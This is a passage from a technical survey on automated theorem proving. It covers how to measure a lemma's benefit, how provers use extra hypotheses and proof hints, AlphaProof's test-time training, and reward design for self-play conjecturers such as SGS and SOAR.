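Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the analysis with newer models. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained an exact copy of a lemma from the library, but no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one solution. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler method without a library nearly disappeared at equal cost. On a fifth of the miniF2F test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method solved 23.1% with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost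 about six times as much, and at equal cost the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%.

A high usage count can also be misleading. Thousands of proofs might use the lemma n + 0 = n, but almost any prover could do without it by proving it on the spot, so it would rank last by reprovability.

### Taking the lemma away

Whether a prover needs a lemma is a question about its success rate. In a removal test, the prover attempts the target many times with the lemma available as a proved fact, and equally often without it. The benefit of the lemma is the difference between the two success rates:

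```
benefit = p₁ − p₀

p₁ = success rate with the lemma
p₀ = success rate without the lemma
```

This needs many attempts when proofs are rare. A standard estimate of the number N in each condition is

```
N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²
```

The constants limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the lemma raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, N is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 attempts in each condition and 4,600 in total. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 attempts in each condition, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. With only 32 attempts in each condition, a lemma that doubles the rate from 1% to 2% will often go unnoticed, because there is a 38% chance that neither condition produces a proof.

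If the prover never proves the theorem, with or without the lemma, the measured benefit is zero whether the lemma is good or bad. Even 1,000 failures in each condition show only, with 95% confidence, that each success rate is below about 0.3%. The test therefore gives no signal on the same theorems where an outcome reward gives none. A stronger prover might succeed often enough to reveal a difference, but the result would show what helps that prover, not necessarily the one being trained.

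A lemma's benefit also depends on the prover's strategy. A prover that uses induction on n may have no use for the product lemma. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge lemmas. For part of their data, they labelled only whether a lemma's conditions hold, because whether its conclusion helps depends on the strategy and is expensive to label reliably.

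The removal test makes a serious mistake with the restated theorem. Given "6 divides 5n + n³" as a proved fact, almost any prover can finish the target, so this lemma shows the largest benefit of all. The remedy is to include the cost of proving the lemma. Suppose the prover proves the target in 1% of attempts without help. It proves the product lemma in 20% of attempts and, given that lemma, the target in 15%. An event with probability p takes 1/p independent attempts on average, which gives these totals:

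| Lemma | Attempts to prove the lemma | Further attempts to prove the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Product lemma | 5 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Trivial lemma | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Restated theorem | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Only the product lemma saves work. This comparison ranks the lemmas correctly, but the rates here are invented. A real system would have to estimate each one, which would take even more computation than the simple removal test.

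### Lemmas that a proof uses but the prover doesn't need

Checking which lemmas a finished proof uses takes less computation. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) report how many lemmas were used in proofs by LemmaNet, a system that writes proofs in Rocq. LemmaNet does not train its model, but its results show how a lemma's use and its benefit can differ.

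LemmaNet proves verification conditions, formal statements that must be true for a program to meet its specification. Before the proof begins, a language model reads the program and writes lemmas that may help. During the proof, the system can revise these lemmas or add new ones in response to errors from Rocq. LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 conditions from C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. AutoRocq, the agent LemmaNet is built on, proved 287.

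| Lemmas in the finished proof | All 364 proofs | The 78 conditions that no other tested tool proved |
|---|---|---|
| Only lemmas written beforehand | 95 | 32 |
| Only lemmas written during the proof | 60 | 17 |
| Both | 57 | 20 |
| None | 152 | 9 |

Most of the lemmas written beforehand went unused, even in successful proofs. The system wrote fewer lemmas during the proof, but these were more often useful because it wrote them for a goal that was already open.

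The counts overstate how often the prover needed help. AutoRocq proved 25 conditions that LemmaNet did not, so the two have 262 in common, and LemmaNet's net gain of 77 consists of 102 additional proofs and 25 losses. But 212 of LemmaNet's proofs use a discovered lemma. In at least 110 of these cases, AutoRocq proved the same condition without LemmaNet's lemmas. (ProD-RL's filter, which deletes a lemma if the proof still works without it, would miss many of these cases. A proof may depend on its lemma even though the prover could have found another proof.)

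Removing one source of lemmas from a system is a rough version of the removal test. LemmaNet proved 328 conditions without the lemmas written beforehand, and 302 without those written during the proof. These figures measure how much each source helps, but not how much any individual lemma does.

The 25 losses show that lemmas can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined each loss and found that in 12 cases the new lemmas clashed with existing definitions. In 7, the system spent too many steps adapting or proving lemmas when a suitable one was already available. In the other 6, the extra material led the model to try a different strategy and give up early. A count of used lemmas leaves out these failures because it covers only successful proofs.

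LemmaNet's results are also evidence against judging lemmas by difficulty alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, the lemmas written beforehand rarely need substantial proofs. A lemma written during a proof about the Linux scheduler supplied the missing step, though it states only that a readable memory address remains readable after 0 is added to it. A system that prefers lemmas with low reprovability would rank such lemmas near the bottom.

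### Benefits outside the finished proof

A lemma can help without appearing in any proof. Proving or refuting a special case may show the prover which strategy to try. *Prover Agent* (2025) expresses this as a lower bound on the chance of success:

```
chance of success ≥ c · e^(I − H)
```

Here H is the prover's initial uncertainty about which strategy will work, I is how much of that uncertainty the lemmas remove, and c is the lowest chance of success once the prover has picked the right strategy. Suppose there are 16 equally likely strategies and c is 40%. The lower bound on the chance of success is then 0.4/16, or 2.5%. If the lemmas narrow the choice to four strategies, the bound rises to 10%. The model is idealised, and a rise in the bound does not by itself prove that the actual chance rose. But the model describes a benefit that a count of used lemmas would not capture. A removal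 test could detect this benefit, provided the experimenter withholds the lemmas before the prover chooses a strategy.

Other lemmas help only with later theorems. The product lemma doesn't help a prover that has just finished the running example by induction, but it may be needed for the next problem. To test for this, one can add lemmas and count how many more theorems the prover proves. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) did so with lemmas obtained by compressing proofs of easy problems. The prover, SGCD, had already proved 554 theorems from a fixed list, and it proved 143 more with the new lemmas as additional axioms. That total of 143 combines 100 runs with different settings and sets of lemmas, and the median run added about 32 theorems. As with LemmaNet, the test measures the value of whole sets. To find out which lemma in a set helped, one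 would have to remove them one at a time and repeat the search on every later theorem.

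## What does a proof under an extra hypothesis teach?

A prover that cannot find a useful lemma can instead make the theorem easier by adding a hypothesis. If T is the target theorem and H is the extra hypothesis, the conditional result "if H, then T" proves T where H holds and leaves open the cases where H fails. A second proof, of "if not H, then T", completes the theorem, because H either holds or fails in every case.

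In the running example, H can be "n is even":

```
theorem even_case (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : 6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  sorry

theorem odd_case (n : ℕ) (h : ¬ Even n) : 6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  sorry

theorem target (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  by_cases h : Even n
  · exact even_case n h
  · exact odd_case n h
```

The two cases need almost the same proof. If n is odd, n³ and 5n are both odd instead of both even, but their sum is still even, and the argument that 3 divides the sum is the same for every n. A prover that has finished the even case therefore already has most of the proof for the odd one.

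A prover can also complete a conditional result by proving H itself. This is possible if H is "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)", which holds for every n and is therefore a lemma that still lacks a proof. It is impossible if H is "n is even", which is false for n = 1.

### Hypotheses that make the proof worthless

Lean accepts both of these proofs:

```
theorem vacuous (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h' : ¬ Even n) :
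    12 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  exact absurd h h'

theorem circular (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n) :
    6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  exact h
```

In `vacuous`, the two hypotheses contradict each other, so anything follows from them, including the claim about 12, which is false for n = 1. In `circular`, the hypothesis is the conclusion.

Proving the theorem under an extra hypothesis H makes no progress if H is contradictory or is the conclusion itself, because the remaining case, where H is false, is as hard as the theorem. If H is contradictory, "not H" holds for every n, so this case is the entire theorem. If H is the conclusion, this case requires proving the theorem from its own negation, which is an ordinary proof by contradiction.

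Both faults can be harder to spot. The hypothesis "n³ + 5n is odd" looks harmless, but no natural number satisfies it. A single example is enough to rule out a contradiction. For instance, "n is even" is not contradictory, because n = 2 satisfies it. For hypotheses about algebraic structures, the program Mace4 can search for a small finite example. Circularity has no equally simple test. A very short proof from H is a warning sign, but legitimate special cases such as n = 0 also have short proofs.

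### Keeping the steps and dropping the hypothesis

Robert Veroff developed a systematic way to use conditional results in older theorem provers, which search for proofs without a language model. The user first has the program prove the theorem with several extra assumptions, then removes one and searches again, using the steps of all earlier proofs as a guide. The user repeats this until no extra assumptions remain. Veroff (2019), in *Prover9 and Its Application to Challenging Problems in Mathematics*, calls the earlier proofs "proof sketches".

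The steps can be useful even though the old proof breaks down without its assumption. Consider the proof for even n:

| Step | Does the proof of this step use "n is even"? | Is the step true for every n? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 divides n³ | Yes | No |
| 2 divides 5n | Yes | No |
| 2 divides n³ + 5n | Yes | Yes, but it needs a new proof |
| 3 divides n³ + 5n | No | Yes, with the same proof |

When the prover drops the assumption, it can keep the last step unchanged. The third step is still a worthwhile goal, but the prover needs another way to reach it because the first two steps are false for odd n.

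Prover9, the program Veroff uses, works with clauses and searches for a contradiction, like the first-order provers described earlier. It keeps a list of clauses it has derived but not yet used. It repeatedly picks one, combines it with the clauses it picked before and adds the results to the list. By default, at most about one pick in nine is the oldest clause, and the others are the lightest, meaning those with the fewest symbols. The list can grow much faster than Prover9 can work through it, so a long clause may stay on the list indefinitely even if the proof requires it.

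Hints change this order. The user supplies the steps of earlier proofs as hints, and Prover9 compares every new clause with them. If a clause is the same as a hint or more general, Prover9 picks it as soon as possible, starting with the lightest when several match. Prover9 still has to derive the clause from the axioms, so a hint is not an assumption. A false or irrelevant hint can waste time but can't make a proof invalid.

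Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, gives an example of how much hints can shorten a search. Prover9 first proved a theorem in algebra after picking 935 clauses. Given the 470 steps of that proof as hints, it found a 265-step proof after picking only 169 clauses. Both runs used the same theorem and assumptions, so the example doesn't show how well steps transfer from an easier version of the theorem.

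### Loops with abelian inner mappings

The method's most ambitious use is on algebraic structures called loops. A loop has a multiplication with an identity element, and each element appears exactly once in every row and column of the multiplication table. The multiplication need not satisfy xy = yx or (xy)z = x(yz). Certain rearrangements of the loop, called inner mappings, measure how far it departs from these two laws. In an AIM loop (for "abelian inner mappings"), applying any two inner mappings in either order gives the same result.

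In *Loops with abelian inner mapping groups*, Kinyon, Veroff and Vojtěchovský (2015) conjecture that an AIM loop becomes an abelian group when one divides out its nucleus, and a group when one divides out its centre. The conjecture suits an automatic prover because it amounts to seven equations. One of them requires the associator of any three elements, which measures the difference between (xy)z and x(yz), to commute with every element.

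The team could not prove this for all AIM loops, but they did for several classes. One of these, the LC loops, satisfies the additional law x(x(yz)) = (x(xy))z. They first proved the LC case with an extra assumption, that certain inner mappings preserve inverses. They then dropped the assumption and searched again, using those proofs and proofs for other classes as hints. This gave proofs of all seven equations for LC loops in general, each between 2,191 and 2,842 steps long.

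The inverse assumption was temporary, but the final theorem still assumes the LC law. The theorem is therefore only a conditional result toward the full conjecture, which was open when the paper appeared. Its proof can still supply hints for other classes, because Kinyon and colleagues found that proofs for different classes tend to share several key steps.

The team also carried progress from one failed search to the next. Prover9's results depend heavily on the term ordering, the rule that decides which side of an equation replaces the other. A program by Veroff runs Prover9 with one ordering after another and adds every clause that matched a hint to the next run's assumptions. Prover9 found one proof only after trying more than 50 orderings, and up to 30 of the runs contributed to a proof. The added clauses don't weaken the theorem because Prover9 had already derived them, but the team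 still had to recover their derivations to get a complete proof.

These results show that dropping assumptions can lead to very long proofs. They don't show how often the method works, since experts chose the assumptions and could keep trying different ones. Veroff says the main challenge is finding effective extra assumptions. He takes them from familiar properties such as commutativity, from conjectures about the structure, or from a hierarchy of theories. For example, a prover can first prove a theorem about lattices for Boolean algebras, which satisfy more laws.

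### Proving the theorem from P and from not P

A prover can try the opposite of an assumption instead of removing it. Beeson and Wos did this in *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016) while proving 212 theorems from Alfred Tarski's axioms for geometry. They used Otter, the predecessor of Prover9.

When Otter got stuck, they added steps from a textbook proof as temporary assumptions. If this led to a proof, they kept its steps as hints and tried to remove the added assumptions. Sometimes they could not remove one assumption, P. They then replaced P with "not P" and searched again, still using the accumulated hints. They report that in practice they could always find this second proof eventually. Two such assumptions, P and Q, could require four proofs, one for each combination.

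One of these theorems says that if b lies between a and c, and also between a and d, then c lies between a and d or d lies between a and c. Tarski originally took this as an axiom, but H. N. Gupta proved in 1965 that it follows from the other axioms. Otter's proof has more than 120 steps and splits into cases twice, each time according to whether two points coincide.

A person can combine the two proofs by stating each case as a lemma and deriving the theorem from both, as `by_cases` does in the Lean example. Combining them in Otter was harder. Beeson and Wos wanted Otter to find a single proof, so they gave it the harmless assumption "P or not P" and the steps of both proofs as hints. This often worked but sometimes failed. In the combined proof, each step Q of the proof from P becomes "Q or not P". This longer clause may no longer match its hint or may exceed Otter's weight limit, and some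 of Otter's rules no longer apply to it. Lean avoids this problem by handling each case as a separate goal.

The use of textbook proofs limits what we can conclude from the experiment about automatic discovery. Without textbook proofs, Otter found 157 of the 183 proofs with 40 steps or fewer, but only 4 of the 29 longer ones. For the other 51 theorems, Beeson and Wos started with steps from a human proof, so people had already done part of the work of choosing P.

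### Learning from variants during the attempt

Hints preserve particular clauses, whereas a neural network can learn a general strategy from a conditional proof, for example that it often helps to split divisibility by 6 into divisibility by 2 and by 3. AlphaProof applies this idea to one hard theorem at a time, using a method that Google DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. *Nature* published a paper on the method in November 2025.

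As Chen and Jiang describe it, the system starts with a trained prover and a target theorem it cannot prove. It automatically generates many variants of the target, millions according to the abstract by Hubert and colleagues. It then repeats its usual training loop on only the target and these variants, which produces a network specialized for that theorem.

Some variants are conditional results in the sense used here. In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, Rute (2024) relays a podcast interview in which Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave the examples of proving the statement for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. Student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai compare the method to how people first solve a simpler version of a problem to find the logic for the full proof.

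A variant can look relevant even if proving it doesn't help prove the target. If n is below 10, Lean can prove the running example by checking each number, but that proof doesn't show how to handle other values of n. Over the rational numbers the theorem is trivial, because every rational number is 6 times some rational number. The even case is much more useful, because its proof contains steps that are also needed to prove the target.

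The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists some settings for test-time training that differ from those of the main training. AlphaProof measures its search in simulations, each of which explores one more path through the possible tactics. In the main training, the first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations, and the number grows by 17% after each failure. In test-time training, it starts at 125 and doubles. After seven failures, an attempt gets about 750 simulations in the main training and 16,000 at test time, so a hard variant quickly gets a long search. About a quarter of the examples the network trains on at test time come from Mathlib or from the general prover, presumably to preserve what it has already learned.

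The system also has some protection against bad variants. Half of the attempts in the main training try to disprove a statement, and a disproved statement is never selected again. A statement that counts as fully proved gets only a thousandth of the highest selection weight, so easy statements are soon rarely selected. This lower weight would filter out most vacuous and circular variants, because the prover should prove them every time. The supplement lists no different values for test-time training.

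Rute explains why such training might help more than further search. Separate attempts at a theorem share no information, so each may waste time on the same kind of subgoal. Branches of a single search tree share only the steps before they split. Training records what worked in any attempt or branch and makes it available to all later attempts.

### More training or more computing?

Google DeepMind used the method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof trained on variations of the contest problems until it found full solutions. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Some solutions took up to three days.

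The results on larger sets of past problems also vary by subject. The table gives the percentage that AlphaProof solved, with the computing time per problem on Google's AI chips, called TPUs:

| Subject | Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | Search only, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
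| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |

(Putnam geometry is missing here because its printed result for 12 TPU-hours, 39.5%, is identical to the one for number theory and looks like a misprint.)

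Results on olympiad algebra rose by 14.8 percentage points and on combinatorics by 4.1 between a budget of 12 TPU-hours and one of 50 TPU-days, which is a hundred times larger. The table has no result for search alone at 50 TPU-days, so these gains combine the effects of training and much more computing.

One can make a rough estimate from the two search-only columns. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the budget by 360. If each tenfold increase continued to add as many points as it did over that range, another hundredfold increase in search would give these results:

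| Subject | Search only, extrapolated to 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 59.6 | 67.9 |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Olympiad number theory | 79.1 | 70.3 |

By this estimate, training adds about 8 points in algebra and 2 in combinatorics, but does worse than search in number theory. The last comparison probably understates the benefit of training, because extra search tends to help less and less. In *Reap* (2026), a much lighter prover solved the same 194 of 244 miniF2F problems with 2,048 simulations per search as with 4,096, and 8,192 added only one more. But *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that its success rate on PutnamBench kept rising by a similar amount each time the budget for wider and deeper search was multiplied.

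A direct test would give AlphaProof the same compute budget for search alone, without test-time training. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) ran a slightly updated version without test-time training and reports that 16,000 simulations take about 0.8 TPU-hours. At that rate, 50 TPU-days would allow about 1,500 such searches per problem. *h1* (2026) notes that earlier work very rarely compares provers at equal compute. The best direct evidence so far comes from *Aristotle*, which reports a gain from retraining at equal search but gives no figures.

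The results by subject also combine all kinds of variant, so they don't show how much AlphaProof learned from extra hypotheses. One could measure this by repeating the training once with only special cases and once with only other variants, using the same amount of compute each time.

Such experiments would take a lot of compute. *NanoProof* (2026) cites a figure of 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. At 500 TPU-days per problem, test-time training on 160 problems uses as much. Adding variants to the ordinary training set takes less compute, and many theorems can benefit from them there. *Seed-Prover* does this with easier versions of problems that are too hard for its prover.

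### Credit for weaker hypotheses

AlphaProof treats each variant as a separate theorem, so it counts a proof for even n the same as a proof for multiples of 6, although the first covers more of the target. It seems natural to give more credit for a weaker hypothesis, one that excludes fewer cases. If H₂ implies H₁, any proof from H₁ also gives a proof from H₂. Every multiple of 6 is even, so the proof for even n should earn at least as much credit as the proof for multiples of 6.

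This rule leaves many hypotheses unranked. "n is even" and "n is a multiple of 3" don't imply each other, and neither do commutativity and associativity. The share of cases covered could rank the two hypotheses about numbers, since half of all natural numbers are even and a third are multiples of 3. But there is no obvious way to measure the share of AIM loops whose inner mappings preserve inverses.

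Coverage also gives the wrong result for circular hypotheses. If the hypothesis is the target itself, "6 divides n³ + 5n", it holds for every n because the target is true. It excludes nothing and would get full credit, although a proof that assumes it is worthless. Measuring logical strength alone can't fix this, because any statement that follows from the axioms is, given those axioms, as weak as no hypothesis.

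A better measure is how much work remains. Let N(T) be the average number of attempts the prover needs for the target, and N(not H → T) the number it needs for the remaining case. The credit could be

```
credit = 1 − N(not H → T) / N(T)
```

Suppose the target takes 100 attempts on average to prove, and the odd case alone takes 25. The proof for even n then scores 0.75. A proof under a contradictory or circular hypothesis scores 0, because the remaining problem is as hard as the target. A proof for multiples of 6 scores close to 0, because the remaining cases are nearly as hard as the target.

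No scale of this kind is in common use, and this one has problems. If the even case also takes 25 attempts, a proof for odd n earns 0.75 too, and the two halves of the theorem are together worth 1.5. The values also depend on the prover and change as it learns. After training on the even case, the prover may need only 5 attempts for the odd one, so the proof for even n would be worth 0.95. And if the prover has never proved the target or the remaining case, nobody can estimate how many attempts either one takes by counting successes.

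## What should a system be rewarded for when it invents its own practice problems?

AlphaProof gets its variants from a language model that does not learn which of them were useful. Other systems train this model too, calling it a conjecturer, and alternate between improving it and improving the prover, which is known as self-play. The prover still trains on outcome rewards, but the conjecturer needs a different reward because no checker can determine whether a statement is worth practising on. Most systems reward the conjecturer for statements that the prover proves only rarely, because the prover learns little from those it always or never proves.

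### Hard but provable statements

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a self-play system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. Its language model starts with random weights and would write gibberish, so the system restricts it to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. A search program then looks for a proof. If it finds one, the system measures the statement's difficulty by how improbable that proof was under the current prover. The system trains the model to write statements of a requested difficulty, then requests hard ones. As the prover improves, proofs that were once improbable become likely, so statements must be harder to earn the same difficulty rating.

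Few early searches succeed, so Minimo also learns from failed ones through hindsight, as the first-order prover of Aygün and colleagues does. It extracts hundreds of true statements and their proofs from these failed searches and trains both roles on them. Minimo became better at proving its own conjectures in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also became better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises, without training on them.

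Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, two of the researchers behind ProD-RL, brought self-play to large pretrained models in 2025 with STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover. STP's conjecturer receives a theorem, a proof of it and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem (Chen and Li, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, 2026). *Bourbaki* (2025) describes the desired conjectures as just beyond the prover's current ability, which excludes trivial ones. STP also uses hand-made filters to remove contrived statements.

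The filters are necessary because a statement can be hard to prove without being interesting. A conjecturer can join several unrelated claims with "and", for example, and the prover will succeed less often because it has to prove them all. Chen and Li report that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated rather than deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports a different problem with STP, whose conjectures concentrated on a few topics even when it started from varied theorems.

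A system can also reach harder theorems without rewarding a conjecturer. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) compared two ways of using OpenAI's o3. In one, the model wrote a statement and its proof together. In the other, it wrote the statement first and then had up to 16 tries at a proof. Suppose the model is equally likely to write an easy statement, which it proves in 90% of tries, and a hard one, which it proves in 1%. If it writes statement and proof together, it will prove the easy statement 90 times as often as the hard one. With 16 tries at each, it almost always proves the easy one and proves the hard one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the ratio falls to about 7.

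In the experiment, the separate method found a particular theorem of topology in 5 of 20 runs, and the combined method found it in none. But the separate method averaged 106 theorems per run, against 328 for the combined method. Both methods let the model read its earlier proofs, but neither trained the model.

### Practice for a particular theorem

A reward based only on difficulty does not account for the purpose of the practice. Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, proposed valuing conjectures by their importance to a target theorem. The example target was Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prover could master 100 known theorems and still be so far from proving this one that no small improvement would be visible.

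In Nagashima's design, two variants of a prover compete. Each searches for a proof of the target, collects the subgoals it proves along the way, and uses its search to estimate how important each one is. Each variant then tries to prove the other's subgoals and earns the value its opponent assigned to each one it proves. Random changes to the winner produce the next pair. Nagashima presented this as an early design without experiments. A variant could win by undervaluing its own subgoals, which would leave its opponent little to earn.

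Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct approach, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. In each round, the conjecturer is prompted to write one statement for each target theorem that the prover has not yet solved, either a simpler lemma or a related theorem that would help prove the target. The prover then makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement.

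The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. One depends on the solve rate s, the share of the eight attempts that succeed:

```
R_solve = 0        if s = 0
R_solve = 0        if s is among the highest 30% of solve rates in the batch
R_solve = 1 − s    otherwise
```

The other score comes from the Guide, a language model that compares the statement with its target. It rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 if it has none. The system combines the ratings as follows:

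```
R_guide = 0    if complexity is 3 or 4
R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))    otherwise

reward = R_solve · R_guide
```

The highest Guide score is 8. In the running example, the product lemma "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)" should get it, with 5 for relevance, 2 for its simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary premises. The rubric would still give "6 divides 12" a score of 3, because its conclusion is simple. Multiplying the two scores solves this problem, since the prover succeeds on every attempt and R_solve is 0. The table gives the reward for other numbers of successes:

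| Successful attempts out of 8 | R_solve | Reward if the Guide score is 8 | Reward if the Guide score is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.4 |

Every entry in the last row becomes 0 if a solve rate of 7/8 is among the highest 30% in the batch. Before each update, the system rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1.

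On average, R_solve is higher for moderately hard statements than for very hard ones. The reward is highest when exactly one of the prover's eight attempts succeeds, but the conjecturer can't guarantee that result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1−p)⁸, ignoring the 30% rule. This is highest at p = 26%, where it is 0.65. At p = 1% it is only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail and the statement then gets the same reward as a false one.

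### Results on 3,323 theorems

Bailey and colleagues started the prover, the conjecturer and the Guide from the same model, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They removed problems that were too easy or appeared to be false, then ran 200 rounds on the remaining 3,323 Lean theorems. They counted how many of these theorems the prover had solved at least once, so the results don't measure its performance on new theorems.

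To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted a curve to the share solved so far:

```
R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)
```

C is the number of outputs the prover has generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the share solved is halfway between R₀ and A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

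The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, about 7 percentage points above that of the baseline, reinforcement learning alone. SGS passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million generated outputs. SGS solved almost 10% of these, although it had generated 8 million outputs by then. This comparison favours SGS because the theorems were chosen for being missed by one baseline run, and a second run would probably have solved some of them.

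By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes.

Other versions of the system show which parts mattered:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
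| Without the Guide or any training of the conjecturer | Worse than both, but better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Without the Guide or any target for the conjecturer to read | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Letting the conjecturer read the unsolved theorems had the clearest effect. Without them, it still produced many suitably difficult statements, but practising on those statements did not help the prover solve more of the theorems. Training the conjecturer also helped. When Bailey and colleagues left it unchanged, as in AlphaProof, the prover soon mastered the kinds of statement it produced, and fewer and fewer were hard enough to use.

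There is also weaker evidence that the practice statements helped with their targets. As the prover came closer to solving a theorem, more of the statements written for that theorem were suitable for training. We would expect this if the statements led to the proof, but a prover improving for any other reason would also become able to prove more of them.

### The collapse without the Guide

The version without the Guide worked normally for about 4 million outputs. Then its conjecturer began to generate conclusions that joined many claims with "or". More than 80% of its conclusions eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% in the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

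A disjunction can have a moderate solve rate without being very useful for training. For example, "n² = 7, or 4 divides n³ + 2, or 2 divides n² + n" holds for every n because 2 always divides n² + n. The prover has to find the claim that works, but this has little to do with proving that 6 divides n³ + 5n. Statements of this kind earned a good solve-rate reward. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than in full SGS, but it solved fewer of the target theorems.

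With the Guide, the statements stayed about as short as the targets, and few were disjunctions. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is useful because a proof by cases needs the same assumption.

The Guide clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear how much this helped the prover. The fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both ceilings are this uncertain and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting one curve also doesn't show how much the result would change if the whole training run were repeated.

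The ceilings are therefore weak evidence that the Guide raises the number of theorems solved in the long run. They also suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on the Guide, since the version without it was about 5.4 points above reinforcement learning alone. Full SGS was ahead throughout training, but this is only slight evidence for the Guide because an early lead tends to persist in running totals. A better argument for the Guide is that the collapse came halfway through the run. The harm from the collapse might grow with further training, and a curve fitted to the earlier rounds would miss part of that.

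Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's rubric by hand over a long test run, reading the generated problems and adding instructions against the flaws they found. The finished rubric explicitly penalises disjunctions. A fixed rule that rejects disjunctions might have prevented this particular collapse without a language model, but they did not test one. A conjecturer might also make statements artificially hard in another way that the rubric doesn't cover.

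The prover can cause a different failure. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, it soon wrote almost the same proof on every attempt, so it solved most statements either eight times out of eight or not at all. Both results give the conjecturer a reward of 0, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and SGS levelled off at the same point as CISPO alone. The main experiments avoided this by training the prover only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half.

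### Rewarding measured improvement

Two statements with the same solve rate can differ greatly in how much they teach. The most direct way to find out is to train the prover on a statement and test it again. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, use this as a reward in a system called SOAR. Two copies of a language model act as teacher and student. The teacher proposes problems, the student trains on them, and the teacher earns the student's improvement on a small set of hard problems:

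```
reward for a group of problems = accuracy after training on the group − accuracy before
```

A teacher earns no reward for difficult but useless problems unless the test shows an improvement by chance. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* applies the method to mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, where an outcome reward would give almost no signal.

But the improvement can also be too small to detect. Suppose practice raises the student's chance of success from 0 to 1% on each of 92 hard problems. If the student then tries each problem once, it will fail them all about 40% of the time, and the teacher will get no reward for useful practice. Running the training and the test four times reduces that risk to about 2% but takes four times as much compute.

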